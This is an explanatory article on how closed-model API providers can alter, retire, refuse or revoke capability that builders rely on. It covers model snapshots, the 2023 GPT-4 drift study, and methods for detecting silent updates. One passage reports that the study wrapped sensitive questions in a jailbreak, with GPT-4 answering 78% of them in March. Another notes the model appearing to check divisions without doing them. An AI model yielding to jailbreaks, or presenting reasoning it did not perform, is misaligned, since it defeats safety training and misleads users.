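# Revocability of capability built on closed model APIs

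## What a product built on a closed model consists of

Many AI products are ordinary software that sends requests to a language model running on another company's computers. The business that sells the product writes the software, pays for each request, and never receives a copy of the model. The company that runs the model can change it, retire it, make it decline some kinds of work, or close the business's account. Revocability is the degree to which that company can reduce or remove a capability that a business has built on its model.

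### Weights, and who has them

A language model consists of its weights, which are a vast set of numbers adjusted during training, and a much shorter program that uses them to continue a text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, whether or not its developer approves.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders can only send the model requests through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends text over the internet to the provider, the company that serves the model, and receives the answer. The provider is often also the developer, as with OpenAI and its GPT models or Anthropic and its Claude models, but cloud companies such as Amazon also serve models that others developed.

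Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download. A business that has downloaded such a model can keep running it even if the developer loses interest or goes bankrupt. However, open-weight models are somewhat worse than the leading closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the lag at less than a year.

A model on its own only turns text into more text. Builders make it useful with software called a scaffold, which consists of prompts (written instructions), tools the model can call, memory, retrieval of relevant documents, and loops that carry a task through many steps. They can also have the model fine-tuned, which means trained further on their own examples. On a closed API, the provider does this training and keeps the fine-tuned model on its servers.

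Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Providers distill their own models. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* describes GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, a small voice model from July 2026, as distilled. A customer could also use distillation to move part of a closed model's ability into its own weights, but the providers' contracts limit this. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit customers from using the service to train competing models, and OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 has a similar ban that allows for exceptions.

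### A contract-review agent, part by part

A small firm might sell an agent to company lawyers. When a lawyer uploads a supply contract, the agent marks where the contract departs from the company's standard positions, looks up how the company settled similar clauses in the past, and drafts replacement wording. A closed model does all the reading and drafting. The product has seven parts.

| Part | Who holds it | If the provider acts |
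|---|---|---|
| Prompts: what counts as a risky clause, how to lay out the answer | The firm, if it keeps them in its own code | The text survives, but may work less well with another model |
| Document index: a searchable store of past contracts | The firm | It survives; if the provider's model computed the index, the firm must recompute it with another |
| Tools: code that opens files, searches the index and records edits | The firm | They survive, perhaps with changes to how the model calls them |
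| Test set: sample clauses with answers that lawyers have checked | The firm | It survives, and the firm can use it to compare replacements |
| Fine-tuned model: trained on the firm's marked-up clauses | The provider | It stops with its base model or with the account; the firm keeps the training examples |
| API key: the secret code that identifies the account | The firm keeps the code; the provider decides whether it works | Every request fails |
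| Base model | The provider | It changes, refuses or disappears |

The firm's control over its prompts and tests depends on where it keeps them. OpenAI used to store customers' prompts on its own platform, run their tests there, and host agents they built in a tool called Agent Builder. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that in June 2026 the company announced it would shut down all of these services on 30 November. It advised customers to move their stored prompts into their own application code, which would have been the safer place to keep them from the start.

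A prompt may also stop producing the same results when the model changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) tested 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, three to five times each. The models' database and authentication code stayed consistent, but their output varied on tasks that required strict formatting. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the researchers wanted Python, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. The trial was small and the researchers did much of the checking by hand, but all the models came from one developer, and switching to a rival's model would presumably change the results more.

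The firm's test set is its defence against a worse model version. Chishti and colleagues propose that builders write down what the model must do, group their tests by the kind of damage a failure would cause, and reject any new version that scores below a threshold in any category, since an overall average could hide a serious failure. The contract firm might accept slightly clumsier drafting from a new model but still reject it for missing one clause that exposes a client to unlimited liability.

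Under both providers' terms, the customer keeps its inputs and owns the outputs. This covers the contracts the firm sends in and the notes the agent writes about them. The customer does not own the service that wrote the notes, and under OpenAI's agreement it "obtains only a limited right to use the Services". ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, found the same clause in the version dated 1 January 2026.

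### The path of one request

Suppose the agent sends the model a liability clause and asks whether it departs from the client's standard wording. The firm makes one call to one named model, but the clause passes through several systems on the provider's side, in an order that varies by provider.

The provider first checks the firm's account. Anthropic, for example, requires an API key with every request and uses it to identify which account to charge and whether that account is in good standing. If the provider has suspended the firm, a request that worked yesterday returns an error.

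Next, the provider's router matches the requested name to a version of the model and picks machines to run it. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025. Customers had changed nothing, and the model's name and the API had stayed the same.

The product also includes a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's text. The contract firm writes one for its agent, and the provider can add other instructions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot inspect the provider's instructions. The firm therefore has no direct way of learning that the provider has reworded them.

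A safety classifier, a separate program that scores requests for risk, may block a request before the model responds. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 into risk levels, according to its *Safety checks*. A provider can retrain the classifier or adjust its threshold without changing the model, and some requests that used to pass will then be blocked.

The model runs only at this stage, and its output depends on more than its weights. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in how its service encoded images for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, without changing the models' names. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations, which would include a contract firm that submits scanned pages. The change was an improvement and OpenAI announced it, but the firm's agent would have read scans differently afterward even if the firm had changed none of its code.

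Finally, the provider may filter the model's output. OpenAI may hold back a response while it runs further checks. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a notice of such a check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. Anthropic's classifiers can cut an answer off partway, and the company tells customers to discard the incomplete answer.

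Abraham and Bucknall sort all these changes into three layers. The model layer covers changes to the weights, and the system layer covers changes to routing, system prompts, classifiers, retrieval and tools. The surface layer covers differences between products, such as a company's chatbot and its API. A silent update is a change at any layer that affects behaviour and that the provider does not publicly disclose.

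Anthropic guarantees in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model's identifier stay the same, but says that the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next word from the model's probabilities) can change. It expects these changes to have occasional, minor effects on behaviour. If a customer sees unexpected differences under an unchanged identifier, Anthropic says the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

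### Aliases and snapshots

The builder can control some of this movement through the model name it puts in the request. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, usually with a date in its name. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot at any time. Until recently Claude models had both. For example, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` was a snapshot, and `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the latest snapshot of that version. In October 2025 Anthropic told customers that it typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release, and recommended using the dated names in live products.

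A model's name doesn't always show whether it refers to a fixed version. Anthropic dropped the dates from its model names starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks like an alias but is a snapshot. OpenAI's `gpt-5.6` is an alias for one model in a family of three, while its `chat-latest` points to the model ChatGPT's paying users currently get. OpenAI changed the model behind `chat-latest` on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November, and recommends other models for production use. The longest drift Abraham and Bucknall describe is at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only five of the nine model developers in their sample document a name that customers can use to pin a fixed version.

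Using a snapshot name lets the contract firm run its test set on a successor model and switch when the results are satisfactory, whereas with an alias the new model is already answering the firm's customers by the time anyone tests it. Changes to routers and classifiers also take effect before the firm has tested them, even if it uses a snapshot. The provider decides how long to serve each snapshot. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, the dated name and the alias stopped working at the same time.

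### Four forms of revocation

A provider can take back capability by changing the model's behaviour, retiring the model, refusing particular requests, or ending the customer's access. These differ in how much warning the builder gets, how easily the builder notices the loss, and whether anything can be undone.

Changed behaviour is the hardest to notice because requests still succeed. The contract agent still returns a list of clauses, but it misses more of them or words its findings in a way that the firm's software cannot parse. Customers are not always warned. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires it to email a customer when an update materially reduces what the service can do, and the customer then has five business days to give thirty days' notice of termination. A change in how well a model reads indemnity clauses may never count as such a reduction. The provider can reverse the change,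 but the builder can at most return to an older snapshot, which helps only if the change was in the model's weights.

Retirement is much more orderly. Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be retired, and shutdown is the date from which every request to it returns an error, so nobody can overlook it. OpenAI promises at least six months between the two for its generally available models and three for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models (*Model deprecations*) and gave 61 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For an ordinary customer, shutdown is final. However, Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again, and OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after the shutdown date.

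A refusal comes without notice and affects one request at a time. How easy it is to detect depends on its source. Anthropic distinguishes a classifier's refusal, which carries a machine-readable label, from a failed input check, which returns an error code, and a refusal by the model itself, which is ordinary prose. Software that doesn't check for such refusals could save that prose as the analysis of a contract. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* acknowledges that beneficial life-science work can trigger the biology classifier, so a pharmaceutical licence with laboratory protocols in its annex might too.

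Refusals are also the easiest of the four to get around legitimately. The firm can send the request to another Claude model or have Anthropic's system do so automatically. If the switch is automatic, the response includes the name of the model that answered. The second model may be less capable, and later turns in the conversation can go straight to it for about an hour. OpenAI has a programme that gives approved customers a less restricted service for some biological work.

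A customer that loses its account or contract also loses everything on the provider's side at once, including any fine-tuned model. Anthropic can end its agreement for convenience on 30 days' notice. It can suspend service sooner if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of the customer's users is breaking its rules, or that serving the customer would materially raise Anthropic's costs. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice of a suspension. OpenAI makes a similar promise but may suspend service without prior notice where that is reasonably necessary. OpenAI deletes the customer's content within 30 days of termination, with some exceptions.

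One end user's conduct can cause a builder to lose access to a model. If an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If they continue, usually for more than seven days, it stops the whole organisation's access to the model. A builder can limit the damage by giving each end user a separate identifier, so that OpenAI can block that person alone. OpenAI also distinguishes between individual users and whole organisations when it temporarily revokes access over suspicious cybersecurity activity. Suspensions can end once the customer has dealt with the cause, but OpenAI says it currently cannot unblock an individual identifier under its GPT-5 checks.

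The contract firm holds its prompts, index, tools and tests, but the provider holds the model, so it is unclear how much of the agent's ability to review a contract belongs to the firm. This arrangement also matters for diffusion control, the attempt to limit or slow the spread of advanced AI to particular users, because a provider can withdraw access to an API but cannot recall weights that someone has downloaded. Whether withdrawing access limits who ends up with the capability depends on what people can do after a cut-off and what they copied before it.

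## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In the spring of 2023, many people who used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, came to believe it was getting worse. Some suspected OpenAI of weakening it to save on computing costs, which the company denied. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, suggested that people notice more faults in a model the more heavily they use it, according to The Decoder's *Study shows evidence of degradation in ChatGPT's performance since March*.

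Most of the evidence that the models had changed was anecdotal until July 2023, when three computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley posted measurements. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4 had changed a great deal in three months. Its most quoted number depended on a flaw in the test, and the researchers revised the paper after others pointed this out.

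### Two snapshots of each model

OpenAI's API offered March and June snapshots of both GPT-4 and the older, cheaper GPT-3.5, and the researchers asked all four the same questions. They kept the default system prompt and set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to a low 0.1. Although the paper's title mentions ChatGPT, they tested the models through the API, which is how a builder would use them.

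The final version of the paper, from October 2023, covers eight tasks.

| Task | What the researchers counted | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime or composite? (1,000 numbers) | Correct answers | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| How many happy numbers are in this interval? (500 intervals) | Correct answers | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
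| Sensitive questions (100) | Direct answers | 21% to 5% | 2% to 8% |
| Opinion polls (1,506 questions) | Questions answered | 97.6% to 22.1% | Up 2 points |
| Programming problems (50) | Code that ran and passed its tests as delivered | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |
| Questions for an agent that searches Wikipedia | Exact matches with the right answer | 1.2% to 37.8% | Down almost 9 points |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% to 82.4% | Down 0.8 points |
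| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact matches with the right answer | Up about 2 points | Up about 2 points |

A number is happy if repeatedly adding the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The programming problems were recent "easy" ones from LeetCode, a practice site that judges solutions automatically. The paper is slightly inconsistent about GPT-3.5's March score on primes, which it gives elsewhere as 56.8%.

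OpenAI presumably wanted some of these changes. The models were not supposed to directly answer the sensitive questions, which included a request to explain why women are inferior. The researchers labelled every response by hand. They also wrapped each question in a popular jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model ignore its safety training. GPT-4 directly answered 78% of the wrapped questions in March and 31% in June. Its refusals also became terser, and its average response to the plain questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140.

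The opinion polls were ordinary multiple-choice questions from public surveys. In March, GPT-4 picked an option when asked, for example, whether the United States would become less important in the world. In June, it usually replied that it had no personal opinions. A product that used GPT-4 to simulate survey respondents would have lost most of its output.

Chance explains little of this. When the researchers ran the same GPT-3.5 version on the polls twice, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions. Individual answers can change much more than the average score does. On the medical exam, GPT-4's score fell only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June version had corrected some old mistakes and made a larger number of new ones.

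### The prime numbers

The first preprint reported a much steeper fall in GPT-4's accuracy on primes, from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. These figures received wide press coverage. The researchers had asked about 500 different numbers, all of them prime, and the paper used one, 17077, as its example. In the Fortune article *Over just a few months ...*, Confino (2023) mistakenly described the figures as the results of asking about 17077 repeatedly.

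Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton published a critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology by the end of July. They pointed out that the test used only primes, so the right answer was always "yes". When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March GPT-4 almost always called a number prime and the June GPT-4 almost always called it composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction.

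Suppose one model answers "prime" for every number and another answers "composite" for every number. Their answers don't depend on the number, so neither model has any skill at identifying primes. If a share *p* of the test numbers are prime, the first model scores *p* and the second scores 1 − *p*.

| Test | Always "prime" | Always "composite" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 100% | 0% |
| 500 composites | 0% | 100% |
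| 500 primes and 500 composites | 50% | 50% |
| Numbers picked at random between 1,000 and 20,000 | 11% | 89% |

If an update replaced the model that always answers "prime" with the one that always answers "composite", performance would look much worse on the primes, much better on the composites, and unchanged on the balanced set.

Chen and colleagues added 500 composites to the 500 primes in a version released on 1 August, in response to the critique, according to a reply posted in the comments at AI as Normal Technology. The June GPT-4 called 98.7% of the 1,000 numbers composite, so it got 499 of the 500 composites right but only 12 of the primes. Its overall accuracy was 51.1%, about the same as random guessing. Those 12 primes account for the 2.4% accuracy reported in the first preprint, so the model's performance on primes had not improved.

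The March version's 84% is harder to interpret. If it again identified 97.6% of the primes, it must also have identified about 70% of the composites, which doesn't fit a model that labels nearly everything prime. The likely explanation is that the two teams used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5 and so take little arithmetic to reject. The paper's transcripts show the March GPT-4 rejecting 16450 because it is even. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, to rule out such shortcuts. Together, the two tests suggest that the March GPT-4 caught the easy composites and labelled most of the hard ones prime.

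GPT-4 lost some ability on this task between March and June, but much less than the original numbers implied. In March it used a weak method, and in June it used no visible method.

### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor's broader objection was that readers mistook the study's measurements of behaviour for measurements of capability. A model has a capability if it can do something under a suitable prompt, while its behaviour is what it does with the prompt it actually gets. They explained that models at the time acquired their capabilities in pre-training, which took months for the largest models and which developers never repeated. Fine-tuning came afterwards, cost far less, happened regularly, and could bring out or suppress a capability. One should therefore expect a served model's behaviour to change a good deal while its capabilities stay largely the same.

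The programming results fit this account best. In June GPT-4 began to put its code between lines of formatting marks, which chat windows use to display code neatly. LeetCode's judge can't run a program with those marks in it, so it rejected the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the researchers had counted an attempt to be helpful as a failure and had not checked whether the code itself was right.

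In the revised paper, the researchers also tested the answers after removing everything that was not code. GPT-4 then passed 52% of the problems in March and 70% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 46% to 48%. With only 50 problems, GPT-4's gain is nine more solutions and may be partly luck, but its drop from 52% to 10% without this step was clearly caused by formatting. The researchers still objected to the change, with some reason, because their prompt had asked for only the code and the March version had followed that instruction.

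Capitalisation caused an even larger drop in a separate test of how well GPT-4 followed instructions. When asked to answer yes or no in square brackets, the March version did so correctly 99.5% of the time. The June version managed this only 0.5% of the time because it kept capitalising the word. Other failures were less trivial. GPT-4 followed an instruction not to apologise or mention being an AI 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. The June version was about as good as the March version at removing quotation marks or adding a comma after each word alone, but 24 points worse at doing both.

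It is less clear what happened to GPT-4's reasoning. The prime-number prompt told the model to think step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting that often improves accuracy. GPT-4's average response fell from 638 characters in March to 3.9 in June, roughly the length of "[No]". Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same change when they repeated the test, but thought little had been lost, since the March version mostly only appeared to check. Asked about 19997, it listed the primes it would have to divide by and then said that none of them worked, without doing any of the divisions.

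They conceded that the line between checking and pretending is blurry, and said that writing out the remainder for each division would be clear evidence of reasoning. Some transcripts in the revised paper come close to that. For 3529, the March GPT-4 wrote out a quotient for every possible prime factor, but 3529 is prime, so there was no factor to find. The procedure was a poor test even with its steps written out, because it could miss a factor of 3. For 4323, which is 3 × 1441, the model wrote that dividing by 3 gave 1441 "with a remainder", continued through the larger primes, and concluded that the number was prime.

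The happy-number test is better evidence that the steps mattered, and the critique does not discuss it. In March, GPT-4 correctly counted the happy numbers in 83.6% of intervals when told to think step by step, and in 27.0% when asked for the answer alone. Giving the same answer every time could not have produced that difference. The June version skipped the steps even when told to write them, usually answered that the interval contained one happy number, and scored 35.2%.

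Chen and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether the June version had lost the ability. They tested a prompt that asked for steps against one that didn't, and a third wording might have got the model to show its working again. One successful prompt shows that a capability is there, but repeated failures may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt, so lost capability is difficult to prove from outside. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that they had found no evidence of capability loss, and that it took slightly different prompts to bring the capability out.

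Zaharia and Zou accepted much of this criticism. Zaharia confirmed to Narayanan and Kapoor that the study was not accusing OpenAI of degrading the model on purpose. In *Scientific American*'s "Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time", Zou said it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. The revised paper cites the critique as reporting similar findings about the models' default answers, but still says that performance on some tasks got substantially worse. It attributes much of the change to GPT-4 following instructions less well. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the study in 2024 (Price 2024).

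### When the name moved

The study compared two fixed snapshots, so it could not show that either had changed, and OpenAI says neither did. Customers who requested `gpt-4`, however, began to get a different snapshot.

On 13 June, OpenAI announced in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) that the aliases `gpt-4` and `gpt-3.5-turbo`, which it called "stable model names", would switch to the new snapshots on 27 June. Builders who wanted to keep the March version of GPT-4 had two weeks to replace `gpt-4` with `gpt-4-0314`. Those who did not got the new model automatically.

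Logan Kilpatrick, who worked with developers at OpenAI, had said that the company's APIs do not change without notice, according to VentureBeat's *Not just in your head*. OpenAI did give notice of this switch. It advertised function calling, a more reliable way for the model to request actions from other software, and said the new GPT-3.5 would follow system prompts more reliably. But it did not tell customers that GPT-4 would no longer write out its reasoning when told to, or that it would start adding formatting marks to code. Requests to `gpt-4` went through on 28 June as they had on 26 June, with no change to the builder's own code.

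On 20 July, after the study had made the news, OpenAI added a note to the announcement. The company said that most of its metrics had improved but that performance on some tasks might have got worse, and that this was why it let customers pin a version. After customers asked for more time, it also postponed the retirement of the March snapshots from 13 September 2023 to at least 13 June 2024.

Even people who doubted that GPT-4 had declined, such as the programmer Simon Willison, found this unsatisfactory. Willison (2023), in *20th July 2023*, thought users were probably just noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off, but he also said that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here". Researchers have since developed ways to detect changes behind an unchanged model name, but in 2023 developers mostly had to rely on their own tests.

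### One update, four prompts

An updated model's behaviour also depends on how each customer words its prompts. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) studied this in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, using the task of deciding whether a comment is toxic, which many websites need done. They used 1,000 comments from the platform Civil Comments and 174 discussions from the code-sharing site GitHub. They wrote four prompts and tried each on five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023.

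Two of the five were the March and June snapshots behind `gpt-3.5-turbo`. A website that used the alias would have gone from one to the other on 27 June, with these changes in accuracy:

| Prompt | Civil Comments | GitHub discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction, then the text | 76.7% to 67.1% | 81.0% to 82.2% |
| The text, then the short instruction | 74.3% to 74.5% | 79.9% to 86.2% |
| A description of toxicity, the instruction, then the text | 91.5% to 92.8% | 86.8% to 85.6% |
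| Short instruction, two labelled examples, then the text | 73.3% to 77.4% | 81.6% to 77.6% |

On Civil Comments, the score with the short instruction fell almost ten points, while the score with the same instruction plus two examples rose four. On GitHub, the score with the examples fell four points, though the GitHub numbers are less reliable because four points there is only seven discussions. Still, two websites using the same alias for the same job could reasonably have disagreed about whether the June model was an improvement.

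The Civil Comments scores have a similar weakness to the prime-number test. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that called every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, better than any combination of model and prompt in the study. Accuracy on this set mainly reflects how often a model raises false alarms. Ma and colleagues report similar results for F1, which doesn't reward ignoring the toxic comments, so the pattern isn't just a product of the imbalance. The short instruction led to 96 fewer correct answers, and with so few toxic comments in the set, most of the new errors must have been harmless comments that the June model flagged. A website that automatically deleted flagged comments would have started deleting ordinary remarks.

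Ma and colleagues also compared every possible pair of the five models as if one had replaced the other. In 55% of these comparisons, accuracy rose for some prompts and fell for others. Many of the pairs were never actual replacements, so the 55% figure doesn't estimate how often real updates have mixed effects.

Individual answers were less stable than the averages. Across all the updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. Even when a prompt's overall accuracy improved, at least one previously correct answer almost always became wrong. A builder who checked only the answers the model was unsure about would have missed most of these failures. Ma and colleagues ran the same inputs twenty times at a higher temperature, and in 63.8% of the cases where an update broke a correct answer, the model had given the same answer every time before the update.

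In the GitHub set, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the examples but 90% of the answers that went wrong. Severe toxicity and attacks on someone's code were overrepresented among the failures. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend testing each kind of input separately and limiting how far its score may fall. Chishti and colleagues later made a similar recommendation for builders choosing between Claude versions. Ma and colleagues also recommend keeping old prompts, because a prompt that did worse than others on an older model may do best on a newer one.

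### What the builder loses

When a model changes behaviour without losing capability, it no longer fits what the builder wrote around it. Prompts refined over weeks may no longer be the best ones, and code that reads the model's answers may reject good ones. The builder's test results also stop being evidence about the product, because they describe a model the product no longer uses.

A capable model can fail at a task if its replies don't fit the software that uses them. The Wikipedia agent in Chen and colleagues' study used LangChain, a popular framework for building scaffolds, which required the model's replies to be in a particular format. In March, GPT-4 correctly worked out that two people were both Democrats, but LangChain returned an error because the reply was not in that format. Failures like this help explain why the agent scored 1.2% with the March model. It scored 37.8% with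 the June model, though the agent's developers had done nothing to improve it.

The loss is often easy to repair once the builder understands it. A few lines of code would have removed the formatting marks from GPT-4's programs and left the builder with a model that programmed better than before. Ignoring capital letters would have fixed the bracketed answers. Finding the cause is harder. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia who had built data interfaces on GPT, told Scientific American that developers come to trust a certain behaviour, which then changes without their knowledge, and the whole application starts to malfunction. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their critique that a capability's continued existence is little comfort to customers who need new prompts to reach it.

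Some changes may be hard to fix. If a model now declines to answer survey questions, the builder can try other wordings, but the provider may have made the change deliberately and may reinforce it in the next version.

A pinned snapshot lets the builder put off this work until the provider retires it. Ma and colleagues studied the replacement of `text-davinci-003`, which OpenAI was due to shut down in January 2024, with `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct`. On Civil Comments, the prompt with a detailed description of toxicity had been the best of the four for every earlier model they tested. With the replacement, its accuracy fell from 93.8% to 73.3%. The prompt with two examples did better, at 82.0%, but a builder who switched to it would still have lost almost twelve points.

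## Changes detected in live services in 2025 and 2026

A pinned snapshot protects a builder only if the provider keeps serving the same model under that name, which the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could not test. A builder could check by rerunning a test set every few hours, but this gets expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to monitor a model for about 14 cents a year.

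### One letter in, one token out

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary and then picking a token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and less likely tokens have more negative values.

The researchers send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the top candidates. Providers return between 5 and 20 candidates. A meaningless prompt is enough because fine-tuning or compressing a model typically alters all of its weights, so the probabilities shift even for a prompt unrelated to the reason for the change.

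One reading isn't enough, because the numbers wobble even when the model stays the same. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches whose size depends on traffic, and successive requests may run on different chips. Both affect how the computer rounds its arithmetic. The researchers therefore repeat the request, average each token's log-probability, and compare the averages from two periods. If token *i* averages aᵢ in the first period and bᵢ in the second, and there are *n* tokens, the test statistic is the average absolute difference:

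S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Suppose a builder collects four replies on Monday and four on Friday, and the API reports three candidate tokens each time. With invented numbers, the averages might be:

| Token | Monday | Friday | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "It" | −1.40 | −1.25 | 0.15 |
| "X" | −2.10 | −2.05 | 0.05 |

S is 0.30 / 3 = 0.10. The probability of "Hello" has fallen from about 61% to 55%.

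The builder can use a permutation test to check whether 0.10 is large given how much the individual readings vary. The builder pools all eight replies, splits them at random into two groups of four, and computes S again. If the model has not changed, the labels "Monday" and "Friday" are arbitrary, and the real split should give a value of S typical of the other possible splits.

There are 70 ways to split the replies into two groups of four. Suppose every reading was within 0.02 of its day's average. In 36 of the splits, each group has two replies from each day, and S is close to zero. In 32, each group has three replies from one day and one from the other, and S is about 0.05. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped reach 0.10. The p-value is the share of splits with an S at least as large as the real split's, here 2/70, or about 0.03. At the usual threshold of 0.05,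 the builder would conclude that the model had changed. With more replies, there are too many splits to try them all, so the researchers use a random sample.

To measure the method's accuracy, they made 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise. They compared the method with two existing ones. Model Equality Testing compares the wording of 50-token answers to 25 prompts, and the other compares scores on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The accuracy figure below is the chance that a method scores a changed copy higher than an unchanged model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

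| Method | Accuracy | Cost of sending its prompts hourly for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The new method's lead over the algebra questions is small, and the margins of error overlap, so its main advantage is cost. It is also much more sensitive to some kinds of change. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra questions needed one in 16 to be deleted and Model Equality Testing needed half. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a less resource-intensive kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less.

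### Four months of hourly checks

The researchers then queried 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model on one provider's service. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them on open-weight models. In the table, watching two endpoints for six months counts as one endpoint-year.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes |
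|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Microsoft's Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Seven providers of open-weight models | 152 | 31.5 | 34 |

The researchers saw no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years on OpenAI's endpoints. They would have seen about seven if those endpoints had changed as often as those of the open-weight providers. This is evidence against many developers' belief that closed models constantly shift under fixed names. It doesn't prove that the models never change, because the result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, assuming that changes hit endpoints independently.

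One of the changes on Azure affected GPT-4o, although the model's August 2024 snapshot showed no change on OpenAI's own API. Azure may have changed how it runs the model or pointed the name "GPT-4o" to a different snapshot.

Open weights evidently don't guarantee stability to customers who rent access to a model, because the company running it can compress it to save money or switch to other software or chips. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports instability in hosted versions of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The paper's monitor sends 800 short requests per check and compares the answers with an earlier set. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint was completely stable, while the monitor flagged DeepInfra's at nearly every check. In December, it flagged a change at another provider,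 Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

Providers rarely confirm changes like this. Chauvin and colleagues contacted some of them about the suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 looks harmless. On a Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service splits text into tokens.

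The field study was also much less sensitive than the laboratory tests. The researchers set a strict threshold because they could not check their alarms. They compared each set of 24 hourly readings with the next 24, and counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The change in the invented Monday-to-Friday example, where S was 0.10, would not have counted. A change that OpenAI phased in over several weeks might not have counted either, because each comparison covers only two days.

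The method also covers only some models. On OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints returned log-probabilities. The ten providers in the field study did not include Anthropic or Google. A one-letter prompt also can't reveal a change that affects only long documents, or a safety classifier that has become stricter about biology. If a provider shortens answers by encouraging the model to stop sooner, the first token may stay the same.

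Providers can make monitoring harder, intentionally or not. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter, but not through its own API.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a pinned model's answers to moral questions drifted, although the researchers had used the most fixed identifier the provider offered. One component of the bias they measured halved, while a related one stayed exactly the same. They suggest that such a change may be in the model's policy, such as how often it reasons before answering, and not in its capability. This is one case, but it fits Anthropic's warning that a fixed identifier covers only the weights.

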